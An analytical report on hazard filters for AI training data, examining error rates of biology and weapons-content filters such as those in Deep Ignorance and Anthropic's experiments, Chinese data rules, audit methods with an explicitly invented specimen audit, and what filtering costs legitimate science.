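| Which score leads to deletion | O'Brien and colleagues |

The criteria therefore came partly from Meta's and Anthropic's models, although nobody at either company needed to know about it. When Llama classified terms by their relevance to biological risk, it applied a standard learned in training that no one has written down.

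The team tested Llama on held-out labelled documents and reworded Llama's instructions until it did well. But the expert labels for biology covered only scientific papers, so the team relied on Llama's judgement for the kinds of text the experts had not looked at, such as news stories and forum posts.

Anthropic's experiment had a similar loop, since Claude both wrote the test documents and served as one of the classifiers under test. At the end, Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents themselves and found that the samples matched what they had meant to remove. They don't report how many documents they read. Anjali Gopal, who co-wrote the post, had also worked on WMDP while at MIT and SecureBio, so at least one person with biosecurity experience worked on both projects.

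Developers have to delegate the labelling to a model because no group of virologists could read millions of documents. This makes the criteria harder to contest. If a hepatologist asks why her paper was labelled hazardous, telling her that the model gave it a high score is accurate but doesn't explain why. The developer should be the one held accountable, because it chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have had specialists check a sample of its labels.

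### Governments

China's government has gone furthest in setting rules for training data. In February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures here are from the 2024 document.

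The document lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and content too unreliable for sensitive services such as medical information. Most of these fall well outside what Western developers call hazard filtering. The document also asks companies to pay attention to the use of AI for making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but its list of risks has no heading for weapons science. The method is unusually concrete, though a government could use such rules against political views.

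A company must assess each source before collecting from it and leave out any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People must then check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the assembled corpus, and at least 96% must pass, which allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. Software must also check at least 10% of the whole corpus, with a pass rate of at least 98%. For a corpus the size of the main one in *Deep Ignorance*, the software would check about 41 million documents, and the corpus could still pass with some 820,000 failures.

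The state sets the categories and pass marks, but each company compiles its own keyword list, which should have at least 10,000 terms. Two companies could therefore both comply while deleting quite different documents.

The tests also count only false negatives, which are unwanted items left in the corpus. They put no limit on false positives, so a company could pass by deleting everything remotely doubtful. Finished models do have a comparable limit, since they may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, but there is no equivalent limit for deleted documents.

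The best-known American example is a classifier that screens conversations with Claude, not training data. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about energy, medicine or history. NNSA specialists supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. When Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, it reported about 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

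The arrangement is still a useful model of how a government could help to write filtering criteria. Governments keep much of the most dangerous nuclear knowledge secret, so a company can't work out for itself which details matter. An agency that knows which ones do can give the company warning signs without publishing them. Biology would be harder, because much of the relevant knowledge is in open journals and no single agency has the kind of authority over it that the NNSA has over weapons design.

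### Are developers still guessing?

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (February 2026), Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". She added that some leading developers were left to "make their best guess" and exclude viral data voluntarily.

Pannu's complaint was about models for biological research, some of which learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. She said that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern, so her remark is weak evidence about the text filters at OpenAI or Anthropic. For text, developers have had the WMDP benchmark since 2024, and experts wrote it, whatever its faults.

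Pannu's complaint was already becoming less true of biological data when she made it. She was promoting a framework, which she had co-written and more than 100 researchers had endorsed, that would leave most biological data open and restrict only the small portion that makes misuse materially easier. Axios gives the example of datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. That description is considerably more specific than "everything viral", and a developer could use it today as a starting point for filtering criteria.

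At the end of 2026, developers still have no recognised body to tell them which guidance to follow, at least in the West. A developer that removes every viral sequence and one that removes only the data linked to transmissibility can both cite expert concern, although the first may have deleted far more harmless biological data. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes companies' safety frameworks as useful but "nonstandardized and vulnerable to competitive pressure", and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring outside audits.

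## How often do hazard filters get it wrong?

Developers have published very few error rates for hazard filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that model cards often omit even the amount of data removed. The most useful scores come from three research projects. O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology blocklist, Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's experimental filters for weapons-related text, and Rathi and Radford tested filters for medical text, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

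| Filter | Test documents | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Biology blocklist | Benchmark papers and AI rewrites | Precision 58.28%, recall 98.02% |
| Biology blocklist | The same, plus flagged web documents | Precision 44.02%, recall 98.21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a constitution | AI-written exam answers | F1 0.96 |
| Anthropic's small fine-tuned classifier | AI-written exam answers | F1 0.94 |
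| Medical document classifier | Educational web pages | F1 0.941 |
| Medical token classifier | Educational web pages | F1 0.894 |

F1, which combines precision and recall, reaches 1 only if the filter makes no errors.

The table has no entry for the classifier that ran the second check on the hepatitis abstract. O'Brien and colleagues published no scores for it, although they had 30,330 labelled documents set aside for testing and say it outperformed two older models.

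### How the blocklist treats harmless biology

O'Brien and colleagues did not publish a false-positive rate for the blocklist either, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Multiplying recall by the number of hazardous documents gives the number of hazardous documents the blocklist flagged. Dividing that by precision gives the total flagged, and subtracting the hazardous documents from this total leaves the harmless ones.

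| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Hazardous documents flagged | about 9,590 | about 10,620 |
| All documents flagged | about 16,450 | about 24,120 |
| Harmless documents flagged | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| False-positive rate | about 53% | about 69% |

The published accuracy figure for the first set implies a slightly higher rate, about 54%. By either figure, the blocklist flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the first set, and it flagged more than two-thirds in the second.

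But the 69% is misleading, because the second set contains no new information about how often the blocklist errs. To make that set, the team added web documents that the blocklist had already flagged and that Llama 3.3 70B had then labelled. The 6,637 harmless documents among them account for the rise of about 6,640 in false positives, and the 1,027 hazardous ones account for the slight rise in recall.

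The 53% figure is more useful, but most of the harmless texts in the first set were probably general biology papers or AI rewrites of them, with some material on subjects such as economics and physics. The rate must be far lower on the web as a whole, since the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of the main corpus. A developer that published only the web-wide rate would give a biologist little idea of how often the filter wrongly flags texts in her field.

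The 98% recall figure may be too high. The hazardous documents in the first set were just 2,444 papers and about three rewrites of each. For the lecture version, the team told the rewriting model to keep all the technical terminology. A list of technical terms will catch that version, but it might well miss a web page that explains the same method in plain words or in Spanish.

### What the blocklist deletes from the web

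The blocklist's precision of 58% on the first test set is a poor guide to real deletions, because 43% of the documents in that set are hazardous, far more than on the web. Llama's labels are a better guide, and Llama labeled only about 11% of its sample of flagged web documents as hazardous. If that sample was typical of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist flagged in the main corpus, about 30.6 million of them were harmless. The blocklist's precision on the web would then be about 11%, and its false-positive rate about 7.5%.

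This estimate relies on Llama's labels for web pages, which nobody has checked against an expert's. Llama was instructed to treat borderline texts as hazardous, so a specialist might have cleared even more of them. Both main versions of the filter deleted such documents from the main corpus without a second check, so by the team's own labels, roughly nine in ten of those deletions were mistakes.

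Using a classifier to review the documents a blocklist flags reduces false positives, but the classifier can also clear hazardous documents that the blocklist had caught. If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the two together catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95).

The second check also seems to have helped some kinds of text much more than others. In the final stretch of training data, the classifier often overruled the blocklist on posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but did so far less often on academic papers. A larger share of the flagged papers may have been hazardous. But the classifier was trained on the same benchmark papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, so it may make the same mistakes. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without expert labels for the deleted papers.

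### Documents deleted by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues printed 12 of the documents that failed both checks, two chosen at random from each of six sources. Next to the hepatitis B study is the abstract of a review on whether infections help cause Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. It mentions bacteria and viruses only as possible causes. Other deleted documents include an article on why the immune system attacks transplanted airways in mice, a short Wikipedia entry on combining antibiotics, and an explanation of a common technical problem in sequencing RNA from single cells.

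The filter deleted the oil-price report and the basketball article, probably because both mention Covid-19. The report mentions the Omicron variant because lockdowns might reduce demand for fuel. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about Covid was a common source of false positives.

Two other deletions are harder to explain. One is a StackExchange question about how to stop people from reverse-engineering a compiled program, which contains no biology. The other is a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that translation exercises may confuse the classifier because it learned only from English. That can't be the whole explanation, since both documents must have triggered the biology blocklist before the classifier scored them.

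The team thought most of the deleted StackExchange posts were probably false positives, but it counted discussions of drugs and antibiotic resistance as likely proxy knowledge rather than mistakes. A doctor might consider the Wikipedia entry on combining antibiotics a false positive.

Twelve examples are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if three-quarters of the deleted academic papers had been hazardous, two papers picked at random would both be harmless about one time in 16. The sample also gives every source equal weight, although the great majority of deletions were academic papers and web pages.

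O'Brien and colleagues had no accuracy figures from the real corpus, so they could only conclude from such samples that their false-positive rates were probably high. Casper and colleagues also write that the method removed many benign documents. This is not independent confirmation, because O'Brien and Casper are the lead authors of *Deep Ignorance* and the first two authors of the later paper.

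O'Brien and colleagues were more confident about false negatives. They reasoned that the filters must have caught enough of the hazardous material, because models trained on the filtered data did poorly on the biology benchmark. That is fair evidence for the subjects the benchmark covers. But the filter was built from the benchmark's own papers, so dangerous material on other subjects could have stayed in the corpus without affecting those scores.

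### High scores on synthetic text

Anthropic's F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 are much higher than the blocklist's 0.73 and 0.61, but the test was also much easier. Chen and colleagues ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to exam questions.

Each of these texts answers one question, and versions of the same model wrote all of them. A real corpus contains theses with a single dangerous paragraph, news reports about poisonings, and safety manuals that describe a hazard in order to prevent it. A classifier could do very well on the model-written answers without having learned to handle any of these documents.

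This may explain why the top scorer did so badly on real data, where adding Sonnet and its constitution to the small classifier was slightly worse than not filtering at all. If Sonnet had only cleared too many flagged documents, the combined filter would have been weaker but should still have been better than no filter.

The result may be partly due to chance, because the differences in this experiment were small. Even the filter that Anthropic selected lowered the score on the harmful questions only from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. But if the cause was the difference between synthetic and real documents, as Chen and colleagues suspect, a developer that chose its filter by the synthetic scores alone could choose the wrong one.

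The team's reading of flagged documents is better evidence of good precision, because those documents came from the real data. But it doesn't provide an error rate without the number of documents read or of doubtful cases, and it can't show what the filter missed.

A high F1 score can also fall sharply when a filter moves from a test set to a corpus. Suppose that half of Anthropic's test documents were harmful, and that the small classifier had a precision and a recall of 94%. It would then have flagged 6% of the harmless documents. In a corpus where only one document in 1,000 was hazardous, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1.5% and an F1 of about 0.03. Anthropic could have avoided much of this drop by setting a stricter threshold for the real data. Its cut-off of 0.939 may have done so, but we can't tell from the published F1 scores.

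### Medical text as a trial run

Rathi and Radford improved on this kind of test in 2026 by scoring their classifiers on real documents. Their document classifier reached an F1 of 0.941 on educational web pages and 0.922 on a second collection, about three-quarters of which was academic papers. Their token classifier scored 0.894 and 0.856. Both did somewhat worse on the second collection, which had more science in it. Academic text may be harder to sort, although a different balance of medical and other text could also change the scores.

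The labels treated as correct in these tests came from Claude Sonnet 4 for documents and from the procedure based on a sparse autoencoder for tokens, not from doctors. Rathi and Radford report an error rate of 11% for their best token classifier, meaning that it disagreed with that procedure on 11% of tokens. They describe the procedure's labels as noisy in systematic ways, so the classifier may have been right in some of those cases.

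Medicine is also a far more common subject than weapons. The document classifier flagged 18% of the educational pages, and a filter for such a common subject can have good precision even with a fairly high false-positive rate. Rathi and Radford's scores are therefore probably better than the same methods would achieve on material that could help someone start an epidemic.

Their experiments do show how much a small loss of accuracy can matter. Rathi and Radford deliberately made their token classifier worse by flipping some of its labels at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and a share *r* of its labels are flipped, its new error rate is:

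error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

When *a* is 0.89, randomly flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. Random flips spread the errors evenly across medicine, whereas a real classifier might make the same error on nearly every paper in one specialty.

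Document classifiers also had trouble overcoming bad labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier, used it to label more text, and then trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when classifying tokens, but was consistently worse when classifying whole documents. This is a concern for hazard filters because most delete whole documents, and developers often use language models to produce the labels. *DETER*, the more recent project on medical text, leaves open how sensitive its method is to classifier errors.

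### Rare hazards and low precision

These scores would be easier to interpret if anyone knew how much of a corpus is hazardous. Experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, estimate in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) that only a "tiny fraction" of tens of millions of biomedical articles concerns methods that could contribute to a catastrophe, but they don't give a number.

*RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, used a classifier to search FineWeb, a large web corpus, for security text of every kind. The classifier identified about 0.77% of the corpus as security text. This is a rough upper limit on the hazardous share, since the part that would help an attacker must be smaller. For biology, Llama's labels imply that about 1% of the main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was hazardous, but only under a broad definition and with borderline cases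 included.

The table shows how a filter's precision depends on the share of documents that are hazardous. The figures are for a hypothetical corpus of 400 million documents and a filter with 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Hazardous share of corpus | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.92 million | 3.96 million | about 50% |
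| 0.1% | 392,000 | 4.00 million | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 39,200 | 4.00 million | about 1% |

The filter has the same error rates in all three rows. At a hazardous share of 0.1%, it removes about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one. To raise precision to 50% at that share, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%, or one harmless document in 1,000.

A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic for a fairly lenient filter. The loosest filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed 0.94% of the main corpus, so its false-positive rate can't have been much higher than that, even if every deletion was a mistake.

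The share of data that counts as hazardous also depends on the definition of hazard. Marshall and colleagues divide biology into three tiers. They want developers to exclude the narrowest tier, which includes how to obtain dangerous live pathogens, from training data. The second tier includes general methods for engineering viruses, and legitimate scientists would get it through models with controlled access. The third is harmless biology, including "close-to-boundary" knowledge that touches on a risky subject without being dangerous.

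If a filter deletes a paper on a general method for engineering viruses, the deletion is correct under a broad definition of hazard but a false positive if only the narrowest tier counts. A developer could therefore report two very different precision figures for the same deletions. The benchmark in *BioTIER* can't be used to choose between them, because it consists of 542 questions for a finished model and contains no labelled documents for testing a filter.

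If 0.1% of the documents were hazardous, the hypothetical filter would also miss 8,000 hazardous documents and leave them among nearly 396 million others. A reviewer would have to read about 49,000 of the kept documents, on average, to find one hazardous document.

*Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in training data, also found no convincing way to check for false negatives. The researchers used language models to pick out extremist documents from a random sample of 200,000 in an open corpus called Dolma. They checked the selected documents for false positives with another model, and an expert then read ten texts for each definition of extremism. But rereading everything the models had passed over was impractical, and a small sample of it would probably contain too few extremist texts to give a good estimate of how many had been missed.

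It is also not known how many misses are acceptable. A larger model can often learn more from a few examples than a smaller one can, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. The 8,000 missed documents might be too few to teach a small research model much but enough to teach a large commercial one.

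## How can errors on scientific literature be audited?

A full audit of a hazard filter would need the removed papers, the kept papers, the filter's scores and a lot of specialists' time. None of the developers discussed so far has published such an audit, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, some of them on material unrelated to weapons.

### Checking the removed papers

Auditors should start by measuring what share of each field's papers the filter removed, which doesn't require experts. If the corpus records each paper's field, they can calculate these shares exactly. Otherwise, they have to sort a random sample of papers by field and estimate the shares with confidence intervals.

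An overall removal rate is not enough, because a small field barely affects it. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the papers in a field of 2,000 and 1% of the other papers in a collection of 10 million. The overall removal rate is 1.02%. A random sample of 500 removed papers would include about nine from that field, and specialists could label all nine correctly without realising that the filter had removed most of the field.

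Next, the auditors draw removed papers at random within each discipline, type of journal, language and band of classifier scores. They sample by language because a classifier trained only on English may behave oddly on other languages. Score bands help them locate the fault. Raising the threshold would keep a harmless paper that scored just above it, but a harmless paper that scored 0.99 suggests a problem with the training examples. The auditors therefore need the classifier's scores. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that some standard measures of precision and recall are impossible to compute for commercial services that don't release their probability scores.

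A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of removed papers that are harmless. If specialists find 15 of 20 removed papers harmless, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 51% to 91%. If they find 150 of 200 harmless, it runs from about 68% to 81%. Auditing 20 fields with 200 papers each takes 4,000 readings, or 8,000 if two people read each paper.

The specialists should not know which papers the filter removed, since someone who knows that software has flagged a paper will probably look harder for a reason to remove it. The auditors can prevent this by mixing in papers that the filter kept. They should also ask the specialists two separate questions: does the paper meet the written criteria, and would it help someone do serious harm? If the answer to both is no, as it probably would be for the hepatitis abstract, the classifier made a mistake. A paper on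 gene therapy might meet the criteria and still strike a specialist as harmless. In that case, the developer should reconsider the criteria, since retraining the classifier won't help.

*RARE* (2026), which presents a test for document-search systems, includes a small audit in which eight researchers judged 480 items that a language model had screened, half of which it had passed and half rejected. At one of the two screening steps, the model had rejected 69 of the 77 faulty items in the sample, a recall of 89.6%. The other 8 were among the 120 sampled items it had passed at that step. This recall figure depends on the even split. If the model had really passed nine items for every one it rejected, its recall would be only about 49%. Auditors who sample evenly have to weight their results to match the real proportions before they report recall.

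### Looking for what the filter missed

Hazards are so rare among kept papers that even a clean sample proves little. Suppose that auditors read 3,000 documents, drawn at random from 400 million that a filter has kept, and find no hazard. The 95% upper bound on the hazardous share, *p*, is the value at which such a clean sample would turn up only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a *p* of about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. In a corpus of 400 million documents, that bound still allows 400,000 hazardous ones. If only one document in 1,000 was hazardous to begin with, a filter that removed nothing would pass this test about one time in 20. The 4,000 items in China's sampling rule would do little better. To lower the bound to 8,000 documents, the auditors would have to read about 150,000 without finding a hazard. At five minutes each, that would take 12,500 hours.

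Auditors can find mistakes much faster by reading documents that scored just below the threshold. But this won't uncover hazards that the classifier confidently scored as harmless, or tighten the bound on how many there are. Documents that pass a blocklist never receive a score, so an auditor would also need to run the classifier on a sample of those.

Another remedy is for auditors to plant documents they know to be hazardous in a copy of the corpus, run the filter on that copy, and count how many of the planted documents it removes. If it catches 294 of 300, the miss rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. The result applies only to the kinds of document they planted. People who haven't seen the filter's criteria should choose the planted texts, so that the test doesn't share a source with the filter, as the test of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist did. The set should include translations,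 explanations in plain language and long theses with one dangerous chapter. Proxy knowledge would be safer to plant than real hazardous knowledge, and the developer must keep the copy out of training.

A second classifier can help to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

total hazards = (found by filter × found by second classifier) / found by both

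Suppose experts confirm that the filter removed 9,000 hazardous documents and the second classifier flagged 8,000, with 7,200 on both lists. The estimated total is 10,000, so the filter missed about 1,000, and the second classifier also missed about 200 of those. This calculation assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same documents, the estimated total will be too low.

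*DEMUN* (2026) searched 4 million library images for sheet music. To estimate how many images its preliminary filter missed, the team retrained the filter from a different random starting point and found that the new version missed 1–2% of 1,507 known images of music. The paper describes this as an estimate of only the "non-systematic" misses. If every version of the filter overlooked some unusual kind of notation, retraining would not reveal it. A second hazard classifier used to check the first should therefore be trained on different papers, labelled by different experts.

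*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest public trial on scientific literature and proposes using its method to filter pretraining data. The researchers screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post work before peer review. A keyword list picked out 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work altered the range of species a pathogen can infect. It flagged 232 papers.

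As a control, the team also scored 500 random papers without any of the listed keywords, and these averaged only 0.02. That is reassuring, but even if none of the 500 was hazardous, about 300 of the 50,352 papers without keywords still could be. The scores also depended heavily on the model. Papers with keywords averaged 1.16 when GPT-4.1 scored them, but 0.19 when the open-weight gpt-oss-120b did. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human check to show which model was more accurate.

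### When specialists disagree

All of these calculations treat a specialist's label as correct, but specialists in dual-use research often disagree. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each. On some projects, the reviewers' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two reviewers who assessed the same project agreed, on average, on only about 60% of the possible safety measures. The reviewers' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%, although they all had the same US government definition to refer to.

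The projects were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and the reviewers worked alone, so panels discussing ordinary papers would probably agree more often. But a panel can miss a fairly common opinion by chance. One project used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and two of the eight experts who gave a view on it wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts shared that view, a random panel of five would include none of them about 24% of the time.

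A narrower question may help experts agree. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts rated demonstrations of software flaws by how much work an attacker would still have to do to turn them into a usable attack. Pairs of experts chose the same one of four levels 52.5% of the time, but agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.615, below Krippendorff's own minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

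Disagreement on that scale can change a reported error rate considerably. Suppose two specialists read the same removed papers, each labels half of them hazardous, and they disagree on 17.6%, the same rate as the security experts. The filter's precision is about 41% if a paper counts as hazardous only when both label it hazardous, and about 59% if one label is enough. An audit should report both figures.

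Labelling errors distort the results more among papers the classifier kept, since nearly all of those are harmless. If specialists wrongly label 1% of harmless papers as hazardous, a sample of 3,000 kept papers will produce about 30 false alarms. At the same rate, 400 million documents would appear to contain 4 million missed hazards. Every apparent miss therefore needs a second, independent reading.

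The usual agreement statistics can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 points from reviews of scientific papers were correct, and they agreed on 85.8%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most of the labels fell into one category, so the estimate of chance agreement used in kappa was about 80%, and kappa was only 0.28, which counts as "fair". Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 for the same labels, which counts as "almost perfect". Auditors can avoid this confusion by publishing how many papers both readers called hazardous, how many both called harmless and how many they disagreed on.

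Replacing the experts with a language model doesn't remove the inconsistency. GPT-4.1 scored each of the bioRxiv papers three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the agreement between runs (alpha) ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Agreement was lowest for routes to making or acquiring dangerous agents, which are especially important for a hazard filter to recognise.

Auditors could also report borderline cases separately. *CARF* (2026), which is about screening research papers for relevant evidence, does this for papers that models wrongly included. Depending on the model, 22% to 34% of these false positives were ambiguous. Training with expert feedback removed 68% of one model's clear errors but only 50% of its ambiguous ones. A developer could likewise fix many of a hazard filter's clear errors before anyone settles the ambiguous cases.

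Even if experts agreed perfectly on how to label texts, their labels would not directly show what those texts would teach a model, which is what the developer wants to know. Rathi and Radford point out that some data improves an unwanted ability without containing the unwanted knowledge. The problem is worse for biological data such as gene sequences. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes it as infeasible to identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions while still allowing related beneficial ones.

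### Testing the finished model

People without access to the corpus can still test a model trained on it. The most informative test compares two models that differ only in the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released a set of such models, all with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. A hepatologist could put the same 500 questions to a filtered model and the unfiltered one. If the filtered model did clearly worse, the filter would be the likely cause. The models aren't perfectly matched, because the team had to repeat or substitute documents to replace what the filter removed.

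The team used high-school and college questions to check for damage to ordinary biology knowledge. It left out the virology and medical genetics sections of the same exam because they overlapped with the hazard benchmark. That made sense for the experiment, but it left untested two of the subjects in which a biology filter is most likely to delete harmless work.

Good questions are also hard to write. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a stricter set by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Small models may also know too little for a quiz to detect any loss. Rathi and Radford had this problem, so they measured how well their smaller models predicted the text of medical, biological and unrelated papers. An auditor could do the same with a few hundred abstracts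 from each field if the model's word probabilities are available. But their filtering had larger effects on larger models, so a developer that trained only two small models, one with filtering and one without, could underestimate what its main model had lost.

An auditor with only one finished model can look for suspicious gaps in its knowledge, for example by comparing fields with similar amounts of published work. Asking each question with and without the relevant abstract also helps, because a model that answers correctly only with the abstract can follow the subject but lacks the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions for a test of this kind, and their filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

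Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of their filtered models to separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. The same pattern in another model might be a sign of an undisclosed filter, although they were not testing for that.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
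|---|---|---|---|
| Paired models | A filtered and an unfiltered model | Whether filtering weakened a field | Which papers the filter removed |
| Questions on one field | Any access to the model | A weak field | Whether the cause is a filter, a thin literature or a refusal to answer |
| Predicting a field's papers | Word probabilities | Gaps too small for a quiz to detect | Whether a filter caused the gap, unless there is a paired model |
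| Questions with and without the abstract | Any access, with web search off | Whether the model lacks facts or skill | Why the facts are missing |

None of these tests can measure a false-positive rate, because a filter could wrongly delete half the papers in a field without any measurable effect if the other half contained the same facts.

### A specimen audit report

An audit result applies to one version of a filter and one corpus. It goes out of date when the developer changes the threshold, the word list or the mix of documents, so the audit report needs to record the filter and corpus versions as well as the error rates. The sample report below uses an imaginary filter and invented figures, and covers only the scientific papers in the corpus.

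**Version record**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Snapshot of 1 October 2026, with 30,000,000 scientific papers |
| Filter | Version 4.2: blocklist of 5,900 terms, then a classifier with a threshold of 0.20 |
| Criteria | Version 3, with a list of changes since version 2 |
| Replacement text | Extra web pages, which lowered the share of science in the corpus |
| Readers | 38 specialists, two per paper and a third for ties, none of whom knew the filter's decisions |
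| Previous audit | Version 4.1, which removed 3.1% of papers |

**Removed papers** (400 read from each row, with 95% intervals; the total is weighted by the number removed)

| Field | Papers | Removed | Removal rate | Harmless share of removed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, except bat viruses | 400,000 | 260,000 | 65% | 60% (55–65%) |
| Immunology | 900,000 | 180,000 | 20% | 85% (81–88%) |
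| Plant pathology | 200,000 | 30,000 | 15% | 95% (92–97%) |
| Ecology of bat viruses | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 80% (76–84%) |
| All other fields | 28,498,000 | 728,200 | 2.6% | 97% (95–98%) |
| Total | 30,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 4.0% | 87% (86–89%) |

The first two readers disagreed about 11% of removed papers, after weighting. Overall, 81% of removed papers count as harmless if one hazard label is enough to classify a paper as hazardous, and 92% if two are required. Separate tables give the results by journal type, language and score band.

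**Kept papers** (28,800,000 in total)

| Check | Result | Estimate, with 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 papers drawn at random | None hazardous | At most about 29,000 missed |
| 1,000 of the 200,000 papers just below the threshold | 30 hazardous | About 6,000 missed in this band (4,000–8,500) |
| 500 of the 50,000 kept papers that a second classifier flagged | 50 hazardous | About 5,000 missed (3,800–6,500), partly the same papers as in the row above |
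| 150 planted papers in English | 148 removed | Recall 99% (95–100%) |
| The same 150 papers in translation | 120 removed | Recall 80% (73–86%) |

Two faults remain unresolved before the next training run. The filter removed 90% of papers on the ecology of bat viruses, and the readers judged most of those harmless. It also missed a fifth of the planted translations. The developer has agreed to correct both faults, and the auditors will repeat these checks on version 4.3.

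## What does filtering gain, and what does it cost legitimate science?

A developer whose audit finds that its filter deleted a million harmless papers can still argue that the mistakes were worth making, because the finished model is safer and has lost little else. Testing that argument requires measuring what the trained model knows, rather than counting documents. Several research teams have therefore trained models with and without filtering and compared them.

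### What the text filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on WMDP's biology questions in two formats. The multiple-choice prompt lists all four answers, while the "cloze" prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing yields 25% in both formats.

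| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| "Weak filter" (classifier used in the final stretch only) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| "Strong filter" (blocklist alone throughout) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

The average score for proxy knowledge fell from 39.66% to about 30%. The filtered models scored close to chance in the cloze format but about ten points above chance in the multiple-choice format. The team suspects that models learn general test-taking tricks that let them answer multiple-choice questions without knowing biology. If so, the cloze result is the better guide, and the filters removed nearly all of the knowledge that this benchmark can detect. The filtered models also resisted later retraining on the unwanted material much better than models whose safeguards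 had been added after pretraining.

The general score changed little. It averages four tests: a 57-subject exam, a test of physical common sense, and two tests of following a passage. The weakly filtered model gained 1.8 points, almost entirely from one of the passage tests. The unfiltered model scored 47% on that test in this table but 52% in another table of the same paper, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

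Anthropic's effect was smaller. The filter that Chen and colleagues selected lowered the score on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would yield:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The number of correct answers fell by only about 9%. If the 0.4-point margins on the two scores are standard errors, the relative reduction could plausibly be between about 20% and 45%. By the same formula, the reduction for the weak filter in the table was about 63%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its models were different.

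Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any harmless test at their chosen threshold. They tested prose, code, mathematics, the 57-subject exam, and, separately, that exam's chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were noisy. When they made the filter too aggressive, it mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target.

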